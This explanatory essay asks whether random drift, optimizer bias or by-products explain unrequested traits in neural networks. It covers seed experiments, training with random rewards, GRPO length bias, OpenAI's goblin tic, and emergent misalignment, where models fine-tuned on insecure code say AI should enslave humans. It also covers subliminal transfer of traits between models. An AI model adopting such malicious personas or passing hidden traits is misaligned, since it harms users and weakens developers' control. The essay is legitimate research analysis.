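According to a more ambitious argument, known as selection for selectability, evolution favors genomes whose common mutations match the ways the environment tends to change. Suppose conditions change every 1,000 generations, and one lineage adapts 50 generations sooner than a rival, which is 2 percent less fit until it catches up. The faster lineage has an average fitness advantage of 0.02 × 50/1,000, or 0.1 percent. Supporters expect something similar in deep learning, where many neutral directions could make good solutions easier to reach.

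Critics reply that a mutation usually spreads because it helps now, and that any effect on later adaptation is incidental. This objection seems stronger for gradient descent, which follows the current gradient and does not select among competing lineages. A neutral feature may well make later learning easier, but that would not explain why training kept it before then.

### Testing the whole sequence

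No experiment seems to have shown a neutral addition, masked damage and lasting dependence in order under gradient descent. Frank points out that the steps are hard to observe in biology too. They should be easier to observe in a network, because researchers can save its weights at every stage. Singh and colleagues' induction task would be a good place to start, since one head is enough to solve it and their software can control chosen activations throughout training:

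1. Train the network with a single second-layer head, A, until it solves the task.
2. Add a head B that outputs nothing while A works but replaces most of A's signal when A fails. Researchers could train B separately on damaged copies of the network and then freeze it. Adding B should leave the loss unchanged.
3. Continue training without weight decay, but add a small random change to A's weights at every step. This damages A without any pressure from the objective.
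4. At regular intervals, remove B from a copy of the network and measure the loss. If the loss rises from one copy to the next, the network is becoming dependent on B.
5. Keep training the copies without B or the random changes, and record how long they take to recover.

Because B is frozen, training can't strengthen it for being useful. One control would apply the same random changes without B, to check that gradient descent normally keeps A working. Another would replace B with a head of the same size that can't compensate for A. A run with B but no random changes would show whether A declines anyway. A run with weight decay instead of random changes would measure dependence that the weight decay penalty selects for. Each version would need many seeds.

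If there is a ratchet, dependence should grow only when B can mask the damage, and it should take much longer to undo than to form. If the copies recover within a few steps, the network depends on B, but the dependence is too easy to reverse to be a ratchet. The experiment would also need a version in which B can mask damage to many separate parts, because one dependency is not complex. In that version, a ratchet should keep increasing the number of parts that can no longer work without B. Researchers could also look for the same sequence in backups that form on their own, since a head built by hand can only show that a ratchet is possible.

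## What do models do where the training signal decides nothing?

Nobody has yet shown that neutral changes build complex structure in a network. If such changes do, their effects on behavior should appear where the objective scores different behaviors equally. Researchers have studied such cases in two main ways. Some train many copies of a model that differ only in their random seed, then compare the copies on inputs unlike the training data. Others run reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to the quality of the answers.

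### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implied another. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent, while guessing would have given 50. Most copies apparently treated shared words as a sign of implication, which works well on the training task,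 but a few took some account of sentence structure.

Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on test data like the training data but behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues made the term widely known in 2020. The two-weight network's response to (1, −1) was underspecified in this sense.

Changing the random seed doesn't always change what a model does on unfamiliar inputs. Nearly every copy of BERT accepted that "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers", and no copy scored above 4 percent on sentences of this type. Something all the copies shared, such as the pretrained weights or the training examples, must have led to this error, so it is more likely to be a by-product or an optimizer bias than a result of drift.

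McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many low points, all equally easy to reach. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned text classifiers lie in separate low regions, or basins. They moved in a straight line from one model's weights to another's and measured the loss along the way. The loss stayed low between models in the same cluster but rose steeply between clusters. On the task McCoy and colleagues used, models in one cluster ignored word order when the type of text changed, and models in another relied on rough rules of syntax. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the 100 copies by their scores on the misleading sentences gives essentially the same groups as sorting them by basin.

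The network with the output w1·w2·x has basins too. If the target is 1, both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit perfectly, but at (0, 0), halfway between them, the output is 0. A run that starts near one solution will normally stay there. Similarly, chance events early in fine-tuning may lead a copy of BERT into one basin, and small random pushes are then unlikely to move it to another. This isn't a ratchet, though, because no further dependencies accumulate to make the early accident harder to reverse.

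Each strategy also lowered the loss in the copies that learned it. Training therefore selected for word overlap in some copies and for some use of syntax in others, and the seed affected which strategy a copy learned.

### When pretraining varies too

All the copies of BERT shared one pretraining run. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a small transformer 278 times, each time with a different seed. The training text stated relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave a city's coordinates. All 278 final losses fell within a 5 percent band.

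They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and only 15 models reached 30 percent. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

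A good result didn't come from lucky starting weights alone. Yang and Park combined the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the others. A run's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights.

The models differed in their internal maps of the cities. Yang and Park trained two poor models to match the internal activity of a good one on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The poor models' accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 27 and 28 percent. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7 percent, even though the outputs became more alike. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks also produced the same output from different internal structures. In Yang and Park's models, such a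 difference had a large effect on what they could learn later.

This is good evidence that pretraining can leave an important property of a model to chance, but weaker evidence that it can produce complexity that no objective selected for. An internal map helps a model predict distances, so pretraining selected for having one, and the seed affected how well the map joined the two regions. Pretraining may also have selected to some extent for the quality of the map, since models with a lower pretraining loss did somewhat better, with the loss explaining about 17 percent of the variation.

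Language models trained on ordinary text seem to vary less. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found them largely stable, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models with different seeds disagreed about the next word. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly reconverged, except for the smallest, which never did. Larger models reconverged faster. The models also agreed more on common words and on grammatical words like "the" than on rarer words with more content. One would expect this if frequent examples determine a model's behavior and rare ones leave more to chance.

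Some differences between seeds persist in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds to test whether training first on artificial data helps models with 3 billion weights. Scores on general language tests improved with every seed, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that language models can retain recognizable traces of their seed. Yang and Park also repeated their transfer experiment with a language model of 160 million weights. Copying internal activity from a model with a strong seed into one with a weak seed raised accuracy on two-step questions from 26 to 40 percent.

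### Rewards chosen by coin toss

The seed experiments trained every model on an informative objective. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with a reward of 1 or 0 assigned at random to each answer.

Their training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

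advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 8 of the 16 answers receive a reward, their advantages are +1 and the others' are −1. With random rewards, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero. Even if the model's answers are often right, GRPO doesn't favor the right ones, because on average it penalizes as many of them as it rewards.

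Yet the model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, rose 21.4 points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse.

The Qwen model also changed how it solved problems. Before this training, 65 percent of its answers contained Python code. With random rewards, that share eventually rose to 95.6 percent. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the output itself, often correctly. Before the training, answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for answers without it.

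If those two accuracies had stayed the same, the increase in code would have raised the overall score to about 59.5 percent, accounting for roughly half the observed gain. But accuracy improved more than in this estimate on the problems where the model switched to code. Averaged over several kinds of reward, those problems accounted for 58 percent of the gain. The model also tended to repeat itself, and Shao and colleagues found that rewarding it only for avoiding repetition improved its scores.

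To test the role of code directly, researchers made models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the Qwen model's score by 15 points without any training, but lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. More code therefore helps only a model that is already good at using it.

### How clipping could favor existing habits

If random rewards push equally in both directions, something else must explain the steady growth in the use of code. Shao and colleagues propose clipping, a part of GRPO that keeps updates small. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, eight in their runs. It compares the current probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) with its probability when the model wrote the answers.

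With a clip of 0.2, a rewarded answer stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 20 percent above its old value, and a penalized answer stops lowering it once it is more than 20 percent below.

| Old probability | Penalties stop pushing down below | Rewards stop pushing up above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02, which is impossible |

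If the token with an old probability of 0.02 rises above 0.024, rewards stop pushing it up but penalties still push it down, so random rewards lower its probability on average. Below 0.016, they raise it on average. The token with an old probability of 0.85 has a floor but no effective ceiling, so clipping can only push it up. A model trained this way should therefore do more of what it already does often.

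Clipping slows the rise in a rare token's probability but doesn't prevent it, because each new batch resets the limits. A token whose probability rose by the maximum allowed in every batch would go from 0.02 to 0.77 in 20 batches. An informative reward could raise it that steadily, but a random one almost never would.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping using three different methods, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although some runs reached high scores by chance. Two of the methods also reduced the number of updates by a factor of eight, so they are less convincing tests of clipping.

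In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the updates was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The difference in size doesn't rule out the clipping explanation. The unclipped part pushes in random directions, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A push in a constant direction would overtake noise 17 times its size after about 290 (17²) updates, and Shao and colleagues' runs were several times longer. The conflicting experiments are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation.

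Chen and colleagues find that clipping makes the model's answers more predictable. Without clipping, the effect of random rewards depends on how predictable the model already is. For a choice between two options, their formula implies that random rewards tend to make the choice more one-sided if the likelier option's probability is below about 82 percent, and less one-sided if it is above. This can happen even when neither option is better. But scores sometimes improved as answers became more predictable and sometimes as they became more varied, so predictability alone can't explain the gains.

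They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards damage them less. They measure the damage as the push toward right answers that is lost when rewards are random. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the average loss is 4 units, and if 14 are right, it is 1.75. But by the same formulas, correct rewards would have supplied a push of exactly 4 units in the first case and 1.75 in the second, so random rewards leave an average push of zero in both. Their argument may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

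### Memorized problems and a low starting score

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen model's training data already contained the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave it the first 60 percent of each problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, both scored zero. Random rewards might therefore have helped the Qwen model recall answers rather than work them out.

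To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance on them. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Shao and colleagues also found that most of the benefit disappeared on a competition held after the model's release.

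Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards also helped a Llama model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. This shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorization. The Llama model had been trained on a stronger model's outputs, and Chen and colleagues say that both the stronger model and the original Llama show signs of having seen MATH-500. A smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test improved less, which is better evidence against memorization because having seen the problems was evidently not enough to produce the larger gain.

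The starting score also matters. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the untrained Qwen model with several prompt templates, the standard text that surrounds a question. The model scored 50.6 percent on MATH-500 with Qwen's own template, zero with another and 69 percent with none. Training with random rewards raised the score to about 71 percent, little more than deleting the template would have achieved. Shao and colleagues found that a passage of placeholder Latin raised the untrained model's score from 49.4 to 68.8 percent. In a related criticism of such studies, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method credited with better reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

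A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), says the cause of the gains is an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help. Still, whether the explanation is clipping, memorization or model strength, the gains would come from what the model had before the random rewards began. Shao and colleagues likewise conclude that the gains don't reflect a real improvement in ability.

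### Why wrong answers can grow longer

GRPO can also favor a trait that the reward doesn't measure, even when the rewards are correct. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave steadily longer answers during reinforcement learning, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues point to another possible cause. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length, so every token in a long answer counts for less.

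Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, split evenly among its tokens. Each token receives a push of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. When the answer is right, the push is upward, and it is larger for each token of a short answer. A model that is often wrong should therefore drift toward longer answers, and one that is usually right toward shorter ones.

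When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy didn't drop. They also found the division by length in several popular programs for PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every piece of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

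The size of the effect is uncertain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, but matters more in GSPO, a later method.

The length and clipping effects are both cases of optimizer bias. The reward is the same for long and short wrong answers, but the formula that GRPO maximizes includes a division by length. Whether training selected for length therefore depends on whether "objective" means the reward or the whole formula. Either way, the direction of the bias is predictable, so this isn't neutral drift.

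### Reasoning text with no obvious purpose

Reinforcement learning of this kind usually scores only the final answer, so nothing directly rewards a model for reasoning in a way that people can follow. Some models trained this way switch between languages or write passages that make no apparent sense. There are three common explanations. The text may be useful to the model in ways that readers don't recognize. It may be vestigial, meaning it helped earlier in training or came along with something that did. Or it may have drifted because it never affected the reward.

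GRPO makes all three possible, because every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If an odd phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, the average update to its probability is zero and its frequency can drift. If it happens to appear mostly in answers that use a good method, training strengthens it along with the method. GRPO also divides by answer length, so padding a wrong answer from 100 tokens to 200 halves the penalty on each token.

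Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was made, already wrote odd remarks before reinforcement learning. It wrote "Aha!" and "wait", and in one answer it interrupted a calculation with "awkward silence". Such remarks became more frequent after reinforcement learning, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. The remarks could still be useful, because a model may stop to check its work mostly on hard problems, where it is more likely to be wrong anyway.

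Removing the text is a better test. Qwen models write code that is readable but similarly odd, since nothing ever runs it. Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards that an answer could earn only if it contained no Python. Under this condition, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting its final answer in a box no longer improved its performance. Rewards for wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, but they helped less on harder tests. Rewards for correct answers still worked. The code was therefore useful to this model, though the model could partly replace it with other methods.

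The same habit hurt a version of OLMo, which wrote code in 98 percent of its answers. It was right 21 percent of the time with code and 40 percent without. Rewards for boxed answers or for wrong answers had lowered its score, but when the model also had to avoid Python, the same rewards raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively. A very common habit can thus persist in a model that would do better without it, so strange reasoning text may not be useful.

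These models could adapt to the loss of code because training continued. Deleting text from a finished chain of reasoning is a harsher test, and its results are harder to interpret, since accuracy might fall because the text carried information or only because the remaining text is unfamiliar to the model. The placeholder Latin changed the Qwen model's score by 19 points, so even text with no relevant content can have a large effect. A fairer experiment would replace the odd passages with filler of the same length in one condition and with odd passages from unrelated problems in another. If accuracy fell equally in both, the model was probably using the content of the original passages. If it didn't fall in either, the text could be vestigial or a product of drift, and comparing runs with different seeds would help to separate the two.

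### Can random rewards create something new?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model writes. In 300 steps, Shao and colleagues' model wrote about 300,000 answers. Code that appears in 65 percent of answers would appear in about 200,000 of them, so any bias in the updates would have many chances to act on it. A behavior with a one in a million chance of appearing in each answer would probably never occur. If it did occur and was rewarded, it would probably not appear again before the run ended.

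Random rewards are therefore very unlikely to produce a complex new behavior all at once. Building one in stages would need some mechanism that preserves progress, because random rewards are as likely to undo a stage as to extend it. Clipping doesn't select for progress, because it favors whatever behavior is already common, whether or not it is a step toward a more complex one.

The experiments with random rewards fit this reasoning, because they strengthened an elaborate habit the model already had of writing code and predicting its output. The seed experiments also suggest that models settled on one of several strategies or internal maps that useful training had produced, some better than others. In both cases, the complexity came from training with an informative objective. Where the signal was uninformative, chance or optimizer bias affected which existing tendency became dominant, but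 there is no sign that either created a new one.

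## Where did the unrequested traits of language models come from?

The experiments with seeds and random rewards were designed to leave something to chance. Developers and researchers have also found traits that nobody asked for while training models for other purposes. Four well-known cases are a fondness for goblins, hostility after training on insecure code, preferences that pass between models through lists of numbers, and spiritual talk between copies of the same model. At first, all four look like traits that no objective could have favored.

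### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. A single mention did no harm, and test scores and training metrics did not reveal the habit.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to "Nerdy", a personality users could select, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy answers were 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so such mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in others.

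OpenAI then compared answers its models wrote to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, one reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them. This would happen if the updates raised the word's logit by a similar amount under any instructions. Adding 1.1 to a logit roughly triples any small probability, so a word could go from appearing in 1 percent of Nerdy answers to 3 percent, and from 0.01 percent of ordinary answers to 0.03 percent.

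The habit then also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI used some of its models' answers as training examples, including answers that mentioned goblins. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company told its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives the full wording of that instruction.

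The origin of the trait therefore depends on the stage of training. Reinforcement learning selected for mentions of goblins under the Nerdy instructions, and their appearance in ordinary answers was a by-product. Supervised fine-tuning selected for them again, because reproducing the word lowered the loss. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5's ordinary answers and their rewards could easily have mistaken the habit for drift.

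OpenAI's evidence doesn't rule out that the reward favored playfulness rather than creature words, which may simply be common in playful answers. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again would test this. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time, so we can't tell from the repair how much each contributed.

### Hostility after training on insecure code

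Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer contained code with a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested dangerous activities to a bored user. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means a conflict with the values or intentions that developers want a model to follow.

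According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on sloppy code gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code.

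The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several controls. Fine-tuning on secure answers to the same requests caused no misalignment. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the code alone was not enough. With 500 different examples instead of 6,000, the effect was small. The insecure-code model also differed from a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It refused such requests much more often but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, so it had not simply become more obedient.

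Later work found some misalignment in the educational control too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the educational requests in the training data, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. With GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 percent.

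### Why the change was so broad

Nothing in the training data rewarded hostility outside code. A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise helpful would have fitted the examples just as well. It is unclear why training did not produce this narrower behavior.

A variant of the two-weight network shows one way this can happen. Suppose the weight p controls a general tendency toward malice and the weight n affects only code. The amount of malice is 3p + n in code and 3p everywhere else. Fine-tuning trains the amount in code toward 1 and puts no constraint on the amount elsewhere. Both weights start at zero, and p moves three times as far as n at each step because it has three times the effect on the output. Training ends at p = 0.3 and n = 0.1, so malice outside code is 0.9. The narrow solution, p = 0 and n = 1, also has perfect loss but is about three times as far from the starting point.

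If p had only a third of n's effect, training would end with malice of 0.1 outside code. The result depends on how strongly existing machinery can already influence the answer. The training objective selected for insecure code, and general malice was a by-product. Training reached a solution with this by-product instead of one without it because of the optimizer's bias.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier experiments in which the general solution was more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. They also varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, to look for a solution that fitted the advice equally well but caused less general misalignment, and found none that was meaningfully better. This suggests that the general solution is easy to reach, though a search over schedules for one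 model and one dataset could have missed an alternative.

The toy network also predicts what happens when the data include good behavior outside code. Such examples require 3p to be zero, so the network must fit the code examples with n alone. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25 percent when instructions told it to format the answer as a Python string. Data that separated the two solutions pushed training toward a narrower one, but it still applied to anything that looked like code. The answers under those instructions also contained kinds of malice absent from the training examples.

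### The persona explanation

The toy network depends on something like p already existing. A leading explanation is that language models learn to write as a variety of characters, or personas, and that fine-tuning changes which one the model plays when it answers users.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such personas inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on text from the model's pretraining and used it to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. One feature stood out among the 2.1 million, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature because, in pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made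 them less malicious.

One proposed explanation is that a bad character makes bad code more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the loss when a model is trained on bad code. This would also strengthen the character's other habits. Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models to give wrong answers, and some of the models wrote about adopting a "bad boy" persona before answering.

Those reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, and the grader gave higher scores to wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example. The scores could not have specified opinions about humans, crime and money, so the details of the misbehavior must have come from somewhere else.

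In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who took part in the insecure-code study, described a similar result from training data that contained no bad behavior. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless answers about things like favorite music, all of which matched the life of Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and to express his political views. Although each answer fits many people, very few people fit all 90. If a persona starts with odds of one in a billion and each answer is three times as likely from that persona as from a typical one, 20 answers raise the odds to about 3.5 to 1. Training can favor the persona that fits all the answers even if the model doesn't do this calculation explicitly.

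The most direct rival explanation is that fine-tuning damages the restraints that safety training added. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the model reverts to default behavior when these restraints fail. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became broadly malicious only after the same fine-tuning, so missing restraints alone can't explain the effect.

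Some of the behavior may still come from the pretrained model's defaults. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmful the answers of pretrained and misaligned models were on each question. On two large sets of questions, the correlation averaged about 0.3, which corresponds to roughly 9 percent of the variation. The fine-tuning data could therefore still have a large effect.

The persona explanation is also incomplete. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features (2026)* found that features for sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger in every model it examined, but most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* emphasizes the data instead, and finds that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts with a similar structure. According to *Not All Misalignment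 Is Alike (2026)*, researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects.

The effect's persistence is also in dispute. Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Because training can reverse and repeat the change so readily, it does not look like the product of a process that locks changes in.

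### Preferences that pass through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger way to acquire a trait, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on them. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often.

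A student model can pick up its teacher's preference for owls from numbers, even if they contain no code for it, because both models start from the same weights. Suppose a network has two weights, w1 and w2. Its preference for owls is w1, and its output on number prompts is w1 + w2. The teacher's w1 increases by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only to match the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights by 0.5, so it acquires half the increase in the teacher's preference without seeing any examples about owls.

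The general argument uses the same idea. Let a be the teacher's small change from the shared starting weights. Let J be a table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output for number prompts. The teacher's outputs then change by about Ja. If the student has changed its weights by s, half the squared difference between the two models' outputs is

loss = ½ |Js − Ja|²

At the start s is zero, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

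s = η JᵀJa

To see whether the student moves toward the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

a · s = η |Ja|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. The student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves toward that change unless the change has no effect on the number outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step, the vector a points against the gradient of the loss for that trait. The student's step therefore lowers that loss too, even though the trait played no part in its training.

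This guarantee depends on the shared starting weights. Without them, training could make the student like owls more or less. For example, the student's number output might then be w2 − w1. To raise that output by 1, gradient descent would raise w2 by 0.5 and lower w1 by 0.5, and the student would come to like owls less.

The argument covers only one small training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts through a full training run. Their teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits using ten outputs, one for each digit, and had three extra outputs with no task. The student started with the same weights and learned only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognized 55 percent of real digits, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

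The student's updates pointed slightly toward better digit recognition in 78 percent of steps. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of less than 0.01. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the small shared component from each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very small component of the updates can evidently produce a large by-product if it keeps the same direction for long enough.

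### How much depends on shared weights?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured transfer between small language models that shared different parts of their history. For each pairing, they counted the students whose preference for an animal exceeded that of every control student:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
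|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights clearly matter, but transfer occurs without them more often than chance would predict. This is consistent with the first-order argument, which shows that shared weights are sufficient but not that they are necessary. Some of the remaining transfer may come from associations that many models learn from similar text. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same overall proportions. These lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer within one family of models and 5 to 36 percent within another. In such cases, much of the signal is just how often the teacher uses each number.

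The same experiments show that the effect develops during pretraining. Early versions of the models could hold a strong preference but passed on little of it through numbers. If an accident of the starting weights alone caused the effect, it should have been present from the beginning.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced much of the transfer in larger models to a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity. The instruction to love an animal adds roughly the same vector to the teacher's activity on every prompt, and fine-tuning gives the student a similar one. When they reset the student's activity along that vector to the original model's, more than half of the student's new preference disappeared.

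The vector also makes the teacher's number lists easier to predict, so training selected for the vector, and the preference is a by-product. For four of sixteen animals, adding the vector to the original model did not change its stated preferences, and none of those four preferences passed to the student. Students also learned random vectors, which had no clear meaning.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent at rank 32 but only to 10.3 percent at rank 512. The preference also largely disappeared if the system prompt, the standing instructions at the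 start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found transfer when they did so in a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

The link between owls and particular numbers is the most arbitrary part of this case. It differs between models, and it is hard to see why an objective would favor it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Accidental features of the weights can therefore affect what one model passes to another. But so far the traits in these experiments have mostly been simple preferences, and a single vector accounts for much of the effect.

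### Spiritual talk between copies of Claude

In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests, Anthropic reported that two copies of the model tended toward spiritual themes when given little more than an instruction to talk to each other. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points and then stays near. Anthropic did not trace the origin of this pattern.

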